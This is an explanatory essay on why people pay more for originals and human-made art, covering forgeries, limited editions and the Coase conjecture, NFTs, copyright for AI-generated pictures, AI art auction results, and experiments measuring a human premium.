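In Veblen's account, the owner of the handmade spoon sincerely finds it beautiful, but the feeling is largely "a gratification of our sense of costliness masquerading under the name of beauty". Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni reply in *Of art and artifice* (Open Forum) that people also value the deliberate labour and expertise in a handmade thing. Comparing the spoons cannot separate these two motives, because the handmade one is also more expensive.

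Status could still explain some of what collectors pay. Shaw reports that the cultural economist Clare McAndrew argues that greater inequality encourages people to copy the spending of those richer than themselves. An original serves this purpose better than a copy because everyone knows it costs more.

Resale gives buyers another reason to prefer originals. Suppose a man enjoys a 50-euro copy exactly as much as the original, but expects to sell the original for 100,000 euros in ten years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that sale is worth about 61,400 euros today, so he would pay up to about 61,450 euros for the original even if he didn't care who painted it. Aubry and colleagues found some evidence that such expectations can mislead buyers. Paintings with high auction estimates relative to a neural network's valuations tended to bring lower returns when their buyers resold them.

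Status and resale value seem more likely to magnify a taste for originals than to have created it, because both depend on what other people want. If nobody had ever preferred an original Vermeer for its own sake, it is not obvious why collectors would have competed for Vermeers. Once people wanted originals, though, that demand could sustain itself, much as people accept banknotes because others will accept them.

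### Snobbery, error or history

The writer Arthur Koestler told a story about a friend who received a Picasso drawing as a present. She took it for a reproduction and hung it on the stairs. When she learned it was an original, she moved it to the drawing room. Koestler called this snobbery because the drawing had not changed and she had no new reason to admire it.

A milder version of the objection is that people give authenticity too much weight. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* points out that everything is irreplaceable in some sense, since every object has its own history. Even a mass-produced chair has been in places where no other chair has been. An object's authenticity should therefore prompt people to think about its value, but it shouldn't settle the question.

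The philosopher Denis Dutton answered the charge of snobbery in 1979 by treating artworks as achievements. He asked readers to imagine admiring a pianist's speed on a recording and then learning that an engineer had sped it up. The recording sounds the same, but the listener was wrong about what the pianist had done. Someone who admires a Vermeer may likewise be admiring how a seventeenth-century painter solved a problem that a modern copyist did not solve. On this view, Koestler's friend did learn something relevant about her drawing.

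Nelson Goodman, another philosopher, argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that knowing which picture is the original can change what people see, because they know where to look for differences and may learn to notice them. Van Meegeren's forgeries are his best example. When experts accepted the first few, they had only genuine Vermeers to compare them with. Once they had a group of known forgeries, they could easily see what the forgeries had in common. Goodman's argument is weak if a copy is perfect, but Dutton's would still apply.

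Someone can be glad that Vermeer once stood in front of this very canvas without believing anything false. *The Vanity of Small Differences* similarly argues that contagion may be rooted in magical thinking without leading people to clearly wrong judgements about art. People can still be mistaken about an object's history or about what touching it does. Anyone who believes that Vermeer's spirit remains in the paint, for example, is probably wrong.

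Prices alone cannot show which explanation is right, because all of them predict that an exposed forgery will become much cheaper. Their predictions differ when only the owner knows about the forgery. Suppose Anna discovers that a thief has swapped her Vermeer for a perfect copy, and nobody else will ever find out. She loses much of her pleasure if she owned it for its history, but nothing if she owned it for status, because her guests are as impressed as before. A ban on resale should likewise matter a great deal to an investor and very little to someone who wants to live with the picture.

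Veblen's theory also predicts that the premium will rise and fall with the cost of production. A handmade spoon from a country with very low wages should lose most of its appeal, while a machine-made spoon as expensive as silver should become more appealing. If people care about the maker, production cost should matter less. If the premium rests on a factual error, it should shrink when somebody corrects the error.

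Newman and Bloom came close to some of these tests with celebrities' belongings. In their 2014 study of three estate auctions, bidders paid more for things that a well-liked owner, such as John F. Kennedy, was likely to have touched often. Bids for the fraudster Bernard Madoff's belongings were lower when he was likely to have touched them more. In a follow-up experiment, people said they would pay much less for a well-liked celebrity's sweater if someone had sterilised it first. Status does not easily explain the lower price, because a sterilised sweater looks the same and its owner can tell visitors the same story about it. Resale value might explain it, if later buyers would also prefer the sweater unsterilised.

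Children are less likely to be thinking of resale. In 2008, Bloom and the psychologist Bruce Hood used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could copy any object perfectly. Children who had brought a blanket or soft toy they slept with were less willing to accept a copy than children who had brought an ordinary favourite toy. In a second experiment, many children valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, but showed no such preference for an object that was valuable for another reason. This difference is hard to explain by costliness. But the children were not buying paintings, so the experiments cannot show how much of a collector's 10 million euros pays for a work's history and how much for impressing other collectors.

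## How can sellers make scarce what a machine can produce without limit?

Vermeers are expensive partly because nobody can paint another one. The seller of a machine-made picture can generate another in seconds, and buyers know this. Printmakers faced a milder form of this problem, since one copper plate can yield hundreds of impressions. Many came to issue a fixed number of prints, mark each sheet with a number such as "3/25", and then score lines across the plate so that it could never produce another clean print.

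### Why printmakers destroy the plate

Suppose ten collectors each want one copy of a print. The first values it at 100 euros, the second at 90, and so on down to 10, and a copy costs almost nothing to make. If the artist charges everyone the same price, the most she can earn is 300 euros, by selling five copies at 60 euros each.

Once she has sold those five, the remaining collectors value the print at 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 euros. She could sell three more at 30 and earn another 90. But the first five collectors can predict this. The one who values the print most, at 100 euros, gets a surplus of 40 euros if he buys at 60, or 70 euros if he waits for the price to fall to 30. He will wait unless he values having the print sooner at more than 30 euros. If the others do the same, the artist sells nothing at 60, and if she starts at 30, they may expect her to cut the price to 10.

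Ronald Coase described this trap in 1972. According to what is now called the Coase conjecture, the only seller of a durable good must charge little more than marginal cost from the start if buyers are patient and she cannot commit to keeping the price up. In effect, she competes with her own future sales. If she destroys the plate, she gives up the later 90 euros, but collectors no longer have a reason to wait.

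The conjecture depends on how buyers behave. In 1989, the economists Mark Bagnoli, Stephen Salant and Joseph Swierzbinski analysed a seller who has a limited number of buyers and lowers her price only after the keenest remaining buyer has bought. In the example, she asks 100 euros until the keenest collector buys, then 90, and so on. No collector gains by holding out, because the price won't fall until he buys, so she earns 550 euros from all ten. A dealer who knows ten clients well might earn close to that, but an online seller facing thousands of strangers is probably closer to Coase's case.

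A promise to print no more copies also protects buyers less than a ruined plate does. In 2012, the American photographer William Eggleston sold 36 new prints of his older photographs at Christie's for $5.9 million. Jonathan Sobel, a collector who owned earlier limited-edition prints of some of the same photographs, sued him, claiming the new prints had reduced the value of the earlier ones. A federal court dismissed the case the next year because the new prints were a separate edition, larger than the earlier ones and made by a different process.

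### A model can always make another

Someone who sells generated pictures can delete the file and the prompt, but anyone with access to the model can still produce more pictures in the same style.

Suppose such lookalikes are free, each collector wants only one picture, and each values a lookalike at 80 per cent of what the print is worth to them. The keenest collector will pay at most 20 euros for the print, the next one 18, and so on down to 2. The artist's best price drops from 60 euros to 12, even if she issues only five copies and keeps her promise.

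| Situation | Price in euros | Copies sold | Artist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate destroyed, no lookalikes | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Plate kept, buyers don't foresee the price cut | 60, then 30 | 8 | 390 |
| Plate kept, patient buyers | Almost 0 | 10 | Almost 0 |
| Plate destroyed, free lookalikes | 12 | 5 | 60 |

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends on it. It may be too low for a decorative picture of a lighthouse. But a lookalike may be worth nothing to a collector who wants a picture by a particular artist, and that artist can still charge 60 euros. Sellers of machine-made work therefore need to offer something that a lookalike doesn't have.

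### Tokens

Sellers can offer a non-fungible token, or NFT, which is a unique entry in a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can quietly alter it. The entry usually points to a digital file and records who owns the token, but it doesn't stop other people from copying the file. Creative Bloq's *Forget AI image generators, an autonomous AI artist just made $351,600* explains that NFTs appeal for generated pictures because the token's owner can prove that his copy is the original, even though anyone may apparently reproduce the picture.

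Tokens solve part of Coase's problem. The program that issues them can fix their number in advance, and anyone can check that limit, which makes it more reliable than an edition number pencilled on a print. But the artist can still issue a second series of very similar pictures, much as Eggleston did with his photographs.

The most famous token sale took place at Christie's in March 2021, when a buyer paid $69.3 million for *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* by the digital artist Beeple. The market soon collapsed. Fortune (2023) reports that total NFT trading fell by more than 90 per cent between January and October 2022. MEXC's *NFT Marketplace Collapse* gives $2.9 billion for 2021 and $23.8 million for a quarter of early 2025, a fall of about 97 per cent if that quarter was typical. The average sale price fell from over $400 at the peak to $96 in 2025, according to BlockEden.xyz (2025). MEXC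 and BlockEden.xyz are cryptocurrency businesses, so their figures are only a rough guide. Several exchanges have closed, including Nifty Gateway in February 2026, according to October Gallery's *Nifty Gateway has shut down, but NFTs are not dead*.

Many buyers had hoped to resell at a profit, and such demand disappears when prices stop rising. Each token was unique, but tokens in general were not scarce, because anyone could issue new ones for very little. BlockEden.xyz counts about 96 per cent of collections as dead, meaning nobody trades them. Hardly anyone wants these tokens, as with the rare minerals that sell for a few dollars.

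The technology enforces whatever number the artist chooses. At Art Basel Miami Beach in December 2025, Beeple showed robot dogs that excreted NFTs. He offered two editions of each robot at $100,000 apiece, and they sold out within five hours for a total of $1 million, according to The Art Newspaper. At the same fair, people claimed more than 2.3 million tokens of *Coin Laundry* by the artist XCOPY, according to Art Basel.

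### Pictures without an author

Sellers usually rely on copyright to keep other people from selling copies, but in the United States copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register a picture with his software as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The judges pointed out that the Copyright Act is written for an author who can own property, has heirs, and has a lifespan that is used to calculate how long protection lasts.

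The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes a little too far in arguing that this one essentially applies the rule nationwide. The court could still take up the question later, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes.

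Thaler's case was easy in one respect, because he had given up any claim to be the author himself. People who write detailed prompts do claim authorship. The Copyright Office objects that prompts give them too little control, partly because the same prompt can produce many different pictures. It also compares prompts to instructions, which convey ideas that copyright doesn't protect. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) points out that the Office left room to change its mind if prompts come to give people enough control.

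The Copyright Office refuses to give credit for repeated prompting. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office saw the case for such credit as another "sweat of the brow" argument, which the Supreme Court had rejected in *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory.

The U.S. Copyright Office also found no good case for creating a new right in machine output. Shira Perlmutter, then its head, argued that such protection would undermine the constitutional goals of copyright. The Constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress, and software can make more pictures without the prospect of royalties. The companies that build the software need income, but they can charge people to use it.

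Other countries treat generated works differently. Under a British law of 1988, copyright in a computer-generated work without a human author belongs for 50 years to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. In late 2024, the British government began consulting on whether to abolish this rule. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court protected a generated portrait of a young woman because the man who made it had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture to pay him 500 yuan, about $70. Another Chinese court later refused to protect generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because their creator could not document enough creative work. In 2023, a court in Prague refused to protect a picture generated from a prompt.

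Without exclusive rights, competition between copyists leaves the artist with no income from the print, as happened with Anna's picture. This matters most to people who live by selling many copies, such as makers of posters or background music. Copyists still take some risk, because they often can't tell how much human work went into a picture, and so whether it is protected.

But copyright protects particular pictures and not a style, so it would not restore the original 300 euros where lookalikes are free. With the invented figures above, copyright would be worth 60 euros to the artist. It matters even less to someone selling a single authenticated version to a collector, just as it hardly matters to the seller of an old master.

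### Being first

On 25 October 2018, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, against an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000 (Dobush, 2018). The French collective Obvious had made it with software trained on historical portraits. Much of the code came from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had shared his own version online. The work was a print on canvas, and Christie's sold it among prints and multiples (The Art Newspaper, 2025).

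Obvious was not famous, and other people could use the same methods, but nobody could repeat the first sale of an AI-generated picture at a major auction house. The next year, Sotheby's sold an installation by Mario Klingemann, who had worked with neural networks for much longer, for £40,000 (about $51,000), roughly an eighth of the price of *Belamy*. The two works are very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that being first accounted for a large part of *Belamy*'s price.

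Sellers can also create scarcity by offering the first work of its kind. In November 2024, Sotheby's offered *A.I. God*, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot with a woman's face. The portrait was estimated at $120,000 to $180,000 and drew 27 bids, as Morris (2024) reports. It sold for $1,084,800 as the first work by a humanoid robot at auction, according to Fortune (2024). The buyer also got a canvas more than two metres tall and a good story about its maker. A plain inkjet print of the same image would surely have sold for far less, as would a tenth portrait by Ai-Da, though no sale has tested either guess.

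### Well-known names

Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, from 20 February to 5 March 2025. Nearly 6,500 people signed a letter asking Christie's to cancel it, mainly because some of the works relied on models trained on artists' pictures without permission. Twenty-eight of the 34 lots sold, for a total of $728,784 (Brady, 2025, *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*).

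The $728,800 total beat the low estimate of $600,000 that Brady gives, but not the $806,100 that HENI's *Refik Anadol Leads Christie's Online $728,800 'Augmented Intelligence' Auction* (2025) gets by adding up the lots' estimates. Both estimates leave out the buyers' fees, which the sale total includes. The published prices imply fees of 26 per cent, so the winning bids came to about $578,000, less than either estimate. AFP's *Christie’s 1st AI art auction faces mixed results, controversy* (2025) reports that 14 lots drew no qualifying bid or sold for less than their minimum estimate.

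Refik Anadol, the best-known artist in the sale, brought in 38 per cent of the money. His *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A*, a 16-minute video loop based on satellite pictures of the Earth and 1.2 million images from the International Space Station, sold for $277,200. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, whose work Christie's linked to a commission for the Whitney Biennial in New York, came second with $94,500. Anadol has also sold *Winds of Yawanawa*, a series of 1,000 pictures made with an indigenous community in Brazil that shares in the benefits, so buyers could also feel that they were supporting the community. The insurer Hiscox put total sales of the series at $31.8 million by August 2024, according to The Art Newspaper, although that may include resales.

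A reputation in the field did not guarantee a sale. Pindar Van Arman's *Emerging Faces* was estimated at $180,000 to $250,000, the highest of any lot Brady lists, and did not sell. Barrat's code had helped make *Belamy* possible, though Obvious had become famous for it. A picture by Barrat and the painter Ronan Barrot, estimated at $10,000 to $15,000, also went unsold.

One lot at Christie's AI art auction was an oil painting by Alexander Reben that grew as people bid for it. Software extended the image with each new bid, and a robot painted the result (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction*, 2025). Christie's estimated it at $100 to $1.7 million, and it sold for $8,190. HENI calls it the sale's outperformer because it sold for about 80 times the low estimate, but that comparison means little when the low estimate was $100. Although the painting was a unique object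 made during a unique event, it sold for less than a 1987 drawing by AARON, Harold Cohen's early art program, which sold for $11,340.

### Botto sells one picture a week

Klingemann's best-known project since then is Botto, an image-making system he launched in October 2021 with a rule that limits its sales. Botto writes its own prompts and feeds them to image generators. Chung and Holland report in *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human* that it makes up to 70,000 images a day. A second model, trained to predict what people will like, selects 350 a week. An online community then votes, and each week one picture is auctioned as a token, which at Botto's maximum rate is one for every 490,000 images it makes.

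The weekly limit is a rule, not a physical barrier like a ruined printing plate. But people who hold at least 100 of the project's own tokens can receive part of the proceeds, and those with more tokens have more votes, so they would hurt themselves by flooding the market. Even so, they have approved extra sales, including an auction of 22 picture-generating algorithms in February 2025. The Art Newspaper gives conflicting totals for the auction: $850,000 for the algorithms alone and $785,000 with a further edition included. The most expensive algorithm, which shows an elephant chasing a giraffe, sold for $127,575.

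Botto's first picture sold for about $325,000 and its second for about $430,000, near the height of the NFT boom. Six works brought $351,600 at Sotheby's in October 2024, by which time 140 pieces had sold for more than $4 million in total, according to Botto (2024). In a review of 2025, Botto's organisers reported revenue of 644.7 ether (a cryptocurrency), or $1.84 million, before marketplace fees. That includes the algorithms, resale royalties, 49 weekly pictures, and 100 ether for a single work from Botto's first year. Subtracting the other items at the year's average exchange rate leaves roughly $13,000 to $15,000 for each weekly picture.

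The fall from $325,000 to about $14,000 reflects the collapse of the token market as well as the loss of novelty. The 100-ether sale helps to separate the two, because it took place after the collapse and the buyer still paid many times the usual price for a picture from Botto's first year. Buyers seem to value an early place in the project's history, which no later picture can have.

The project's income goes to people. Voters and other participants received 138.3 ether in 2025, about a fifth of the revenue, and other money went to running the project. Anyone who holds many of the project's tokens has a financial reason to want high auction prices, so some bids may be a poor measure of how much the bidder likes the picture.

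Botto's organisers have also turned to older ways of limiting supply. In February 2026, they published a book about Botto's first year in 275 standard copies and auctioned 25 unique ones, according to Right Click Save's *In Search of Aesthetic Consensus*. The next month, they offered 20 videos at Art Basel Hong Kong for at least $12,000 each. Each video recorded two hours of Botto responding to visitors at the fair. Botto's co-lead, Simon Hudson, told CNN that he didn't know "how repeatable it is" and called the project "almost singular". He is probably right, because other people can copy the method cheaply but cannot reproduce Botto's history, which goes back to 2021.

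### The Monet that passed for a fake

In May 2026, an artist known as SHL0MS posted a detail from a real Monet, presented it as an AI-generated picture in Monet's style and asked for criticism. He had downloaded the image from Wikimedia and cropped out the signature. More than 600 replies attacked its colour, depth and treatment of light, according to AInauten's *What Makes AI Art Worth Collecting?*, which summarises an article in IEEE Spectrum. The figure in the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, seems to be a count of views. Hours later, SHL0MS revealed that the picture came from one of Monet's water lily paintings of about 1915, as Fakewhale recounts.

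SHL0MS then issued a token of the whole exchange under the title *Inferior Image*, which sold for just over $40,000 after 28 bids. The buyer got a record of a prank that had fooled a great many people. SHL0MS could not easily repeat it, since his followers would now expect a trick, whereas anyone can download the image for nothing. The bidders knew by then that the picture was a real Monet, and the painting itself wasn't for sale, so the price doesn't show what people will pay for either AI art or a Monet.

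### Ordinary prices

High prices like these attract attention because they are unusual. Even at Christie's, where specialists had chosen the works, the 26 lots that sold for less than those by Anadol and by Herndon and Dryhurst averaged about $13,700. Keke, a system similar to Botto, selected 500 works from its early output, and its gallery sold 99 of them as digital works for about $400,000, or roughly $4,000 each, according to The Art Newspaper. A group of British painters also made a version of Keke's Christie's work by hand in acrylic and oil, which gave the buyer an object that the software could not duplicate.

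Newer figures for the wider market look better. Art Basel reports that 51 per cent of 3,100 wealthy collectors surveyed bought a digital work in 2025, and that digital, film and video art rose from 7 to 10 per cent of the value of sales. But those categories include much work that people made without AI, and Art Basel runs fairs where dealers sell such work. Christie's closed its digital art department in 2025 and moved digital works into its sales of twentieth- and twenty-first-century art, according to Artlyst's *Christie’s Winds Down Digital Art Department As NFT Market Contracts*.

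These averages cover only pictures that somebody selected and sold. An average for everything machines produce would also have to include the pictures nobody tried to sell, among them more than 7 million by Botto that nobody has looked at.

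## Do people pay less when they know a machine made the work?

The collectors who bid for *A.I. God* presumably wanted it because a robot had made it. Most people, by contrast, rate a picture lower once they believe that software produced it, and many say they would pay less for it. The human premium is the extra amount people will pay for the same or an equivalent work when they believe a person made it. Researchers find this premium easily in surveys, but have had much more trouble finding it when participants actually have to pay.

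### The same picture with two labels

A label experiment isolates the human premium by showing the same picture to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that a painter made it and the other that software did. Any clear difference between the groups' answers must then come from what they believed about the maker. Auction results can't isolate the premium, because a picture by Botto and a picture by a painter differ in many ways besides the maker.

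This design cannot show whether generated pictures are as good as painted ones, so some researchers vary the real maker as well as what they tell people. Suppose people who don't know the makers pay an average of 10 euros for painted pictures and 11 for generated ones, while people who do know pay 10.50 for painted pictures and 9.50 for generated ones. The generated pictures go from 1 euro ahead to 1 euro behind, so the human premium is 2 euros, twice the gap between the labelled prices.

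### Rules that reward an honest answer

People who name a price in a survey lose nothing by exaggerating, which was one objection to the Stonehenge figures. With an incentivised measure, participants' answers decide what they really pay or receive. But real payment alone doesn't make people honest. Someone at a flea market who would pay 8 euros for a print will probably offer 5.

In a sealed second-price auction, everyone bids in secret, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a print is worth 8 euros to Anna. The table shows her gain in euros, which is 8 minus the price if she wins and zero if she loses.

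| Highest rival bid | Anna bids 6 | Anna bids 8 | Anna bids 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a print is worth 8 to a bidder and the winner pays the best rival bid, bidding 6 instead of 8 never saves her money, and she loses the print when the best rival bid is between 6 and 8. Bidding 10 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then she pays more than the print is worth to her. Bidding 8 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do.

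The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, replaces rival bidders with a random price. A participant states the most he would pay, then a computer draws a price. He buys at that price if it is no higher than his answer, and otherwise doesn't buy. Honesty is again the best strategy, because his answer decides whether he buys but not what he pays.

Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 cents. Someone who values the item at *v* cents and states *m* gains, on average,

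(*vm* − *m*²/2) / 50

cents, which is highest when *m* equals *v*. If the item is worth 20 cents to him, he gains 4 cents on average by saying so and 3 cents by saying either 10 or 30.

By this formula, a participant who states 15 or 25 instead of 20 loses only a quarter of a cent on average, so he has little reason to think hard about his exact answer. This weakness in the procedure adds noise, which makes a small human premium hard to detect.

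### Hours as a sign of quality

One proposed reason for a human premium is the effort heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how good something is by how much work they think went into it. The psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues described it in 2004. In one experiment, people who believed a poem had taken its author 18 hours rated it more highly than those who believed it had taken 4. In another, people comparing two abstract paintings tended to prefer whichever one they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4. The effect was stronger when quality was hard to judge directly, as with a blurred photograph of a suit of armour.

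In this explanation, the hours matter only through what buyers believe about them, which makes it different from the labour theory of value. It also implies that buyers care about labour as a clue to quality and would stop caring if they could see the quality for themselves, unlike someone who values human work for its own sake.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, reported six label experiments with 2,965 people. In one, 789 participants judged two paintings quicker to produce, less creative and worth less money when the label credited AI. The effort heuristic predicts this result, but the experiment does not prove that the shorter estimated time caused the lower valuation. A cleaner test would vary the maker and the production time separately, for instance by describing a painter who finished in two minutes and a program that ran for a month.

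### What people say about AI pictures

The first of the six experiments gave 119 people 28 images, with a random half labelled as AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average, and ratings of how expensive an image seemed by 0.45 points. More than 70 per cent of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels. Horton and colleagues later described two images as oil paintings for sale at a private gallery, to test whether people were only marking down digital files. Participants still thought each painting was worth less when it was labelled as AI-made. They valued works described as made by a person using AI between the two.

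People also thought a painting labelled as human-made was more creative if they had just seen one labelled as AI-made than if they had just seen another by a person. A representative sample of 709 Americans showed the same pattern.

The money figures have the same weakness as Newman and Bloom's figures for duplicates. Participants may simply have guessed the market price, and most people know that generated pictures are cheap.

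Other surveys have similar results but add little about the size of the premium. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 70 people, most of them students, and 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for human-made work. This was a yes-or-no question that did not specify an amount. The questionnaire included a leading question about whether AI art was missing emotional depth. Bowman and Kisling of East Carolina University (ECU) also found that consumers prefer human-made art, according to ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026).

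Rix, Berger and colleagues, in *The Algorithm Discount*, studied why people react this way to digital news. They interviewed 41 people and had 421 others choose repeatedly between offers that differed in several features at once. Their results suggest that the reaction comes from beliefs about how much love and effort went into the product. Separating love from effort is useful, because a reader might want a journalist to have cared about a story even if it took ten minutes to write.

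### Listeners and the AI label

Music offers a better test than pictures in one respect, because researchers have varied both who made a song and what listeners knew about it. In a 2024 study of pop and electronic dance songs, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement asked people how likely they were to listen to a song again and measured how much they would pay to hear it. On average, listeners preferred the AI-generated songs, but telling them that AI had made a song reduced both measures. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop.

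An earlier experiment by the same researchers, also in 2024, used only electronic dance music and found no penalty for the AI label, with or without vocals. Dance music fans may not mind machine-made work, since the genre is built on synthesisers and drum machines, while pop fans may care more about the singer as a person. That could reconcile the two results, but Friedrichsen and colleagues didn't set out to test it, and dividing listeners into groups after the fact can produce differences by chance.

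If these results hold more widely, the human premium would vary by genre, depending on how much the audience expects a work to communicate a person's thoughts or feelings.

### The end of the story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 Americans to read half of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in imitation of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, and all the participants first read a short biography of him. One group then read the story believing that Brown had written it. The other group was told before reading that ChatGPT had written it.

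The researchers stopped the story halfway, just as the professor began replying to a student, and used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to measure how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to read the rest. They also asked how many minutes of dull typing readers would do to finish the story.

Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest differences in authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But they offered practically the same amount of money, with a gap of 0.2 cents, or about 1 per cent. The gap in minutes of typing was under 2 per cent. Neither gap was statistically significant.

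Asked afterwards, 36.6 per cent of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Most of this group said human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. They marked the story down by half a standard deviation when it was labelled as ChatGPT's, but the label made no significant difference to what they offered either.

The ratings and payments may not conflict, despite the appearance of hypocrisy, because the sums involved are so small. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If that relationship applied to the effect of the label, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would reduce offers by about 1.3 cents, or 7 per cent. Abel and Johnson could rule out only effects on offers larger than 0.18 standard deviations, which is between 2 and 3 cents, judging from the p-value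 they report. Their experiment could easily have missed a 7 per cent discount.

Curiosity about the plot may also have hidden a preference. Someone can find a narrator unconvincing and still want to know what the professor does. But readers decide whether to buy a novel before they start it, when the author's name is one of the few things they know about it.

The label also changed how people read. Those who knew about ChatGPT were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect the professor to use AI for his own writing, and fewer of them remembered who said a certain line. Readers in a label experiment may therefore take different things from the same text.

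### Prints at auction

In *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production* (2025), Lane, Pickard and Walker report that bidders did not, on the whole, value pictures more when they knew a person had made them. They sold prints in second-price auctions at Newcastle University. According to their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2024), they first selected pictures that people could not reliably identify as human or AI-made.

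Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) registered *Valuing AI Art* with a planned sample of 240 bidders in four groups of 60. In the two groups that knew who had made the pictures, average bids had a standard deviation of £2.33. With that spread and groups of 60, an experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about £1.20 and would often miss a smaller one. A premium of 60 or 70 pence would still be substantial for an inexpensive print. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a large premium than against a modest one.

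The researchers then registered a plan for a larger version of the study, *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich, 2026), with 1,068 people in Britain and at least 252 in each of four groups. Under the plan, participants bid on either A5 prints or mugs printed with a haiku, knowing whether people or AI produced the originals. If the standard deviation is the same as in the earlier study, groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 58 pence.

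The plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), describes an auction in which each person receives £12 and bids on ten items against three others. Only one randomly chosen round counts, so nobody has to save money for a later item or bid less because they have already won a print. The researchers also tell bidders why an honest bid is best and give them a practice exercise. They expected lower bids for AI work on both prints and mugs, despite their earlier result.

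The university's announcement of *A Silver Lining?*, a working paper by Lane, Pickard and colleagues (2026), does not include the findings. The new title is less negative than the old one, possibly because the answer has changed, but a title phrased as a question is poor evidence of a human premium.

### Games by people and by AI

The most thorough experiment with real payments concerns computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, recruited 1,025 Americans, some to design games and others to buy them. Each designer started with a plain game, such as a Tetris-like one, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI system that wrote the code. For the competing games, a language model wrote one set of instructions without human help and without trying out the game.

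Buyers then said how much they would pay to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one, under rules that rewarded honest answers. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's designs and 37 cents for people's. In a later study, games by professionals from the creative industries did better than amateurs' games but worse than the AI's.

Across the pooled studies, buyers who didn't know who had designed each game valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, compared with 6.0 cents more among buyers who did know. The human premium, calculated as in the example with painted and generated pictures, is the difference of 0.8 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero.

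Neither inattention to the labels nor correct guessing by the uninformed buyers explains this result. Buyers who saw the labels later recalled the designer correctly for 92.8 per cent of the games. The uninformed buyers gave the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of being made by a human, and the human games a 58 per cent chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann also told some buyers that their money would go to the human designer and others that it would not. This made no difference to the gap. The result contrasts with the readers who said they would pay more for human writing because they cared about writers' livelihoods, although a bonus in an online study contributes little to a stranger's livelihood.

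This experiment is strong evidence against a large premium for human direction of a cheap digital product. But the estimate of 0.8 cents is imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so a human premium of about 15 per cent remains possible. The experiment also compared games that a person designed with AI with games that an AI designed alone. A machine wrote all the code, so the experiment did not test whether buyers would pay more for a handmade game.

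Amateur designers had predicted that their games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Artists who count on buyers recognising their superior taste may therefore be too confident, at least for work of this kind.

People can also prefer machine-made pictures for their quality. For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned company logos, watercolour landscapes and charcoal drawings of animals, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make versions of them. People rated the generated versions as more creative and bid more for them in the landscape group. Because the study compared different pictures, it doesn't measure how much extra people will pay for human work. But artists may need such a premium just to match the price of a generated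 picture.

### Is the difference only talk?

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that people say they value human work more but don't pay more for it. Most of the studies fit this explanation. Horton and colleagues found that people stated much lower values for machine-made work, while Abel and Johnson, Lane and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference when people paid. People may also say they support human artists because they think it sounds more respectable than admitting indifference.

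The difference between hypothetical and real payment can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment with dance music found no penalty even in what people said. The studies also differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Horton and colleagues asked about gallery paintings, while Conlon and Schwardmann sold a minute of play. To isolate it, researchers would have to ask about the same works with the same labels twice, once hypothetically and once with real money.

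People may discount AI work mainly when they see it next to human work. Horton and colleagues found that the AI label lowered ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity when each person saw both labels. In a second experiment, with 415 people, nobody saw both labels, and those differences mostly disappeared. However, people still thought the AI images less skilful and less expensive. Side-by-side comparison therefore seems to explain much of the drop in aesthetic ratings but not the lower monetary value.

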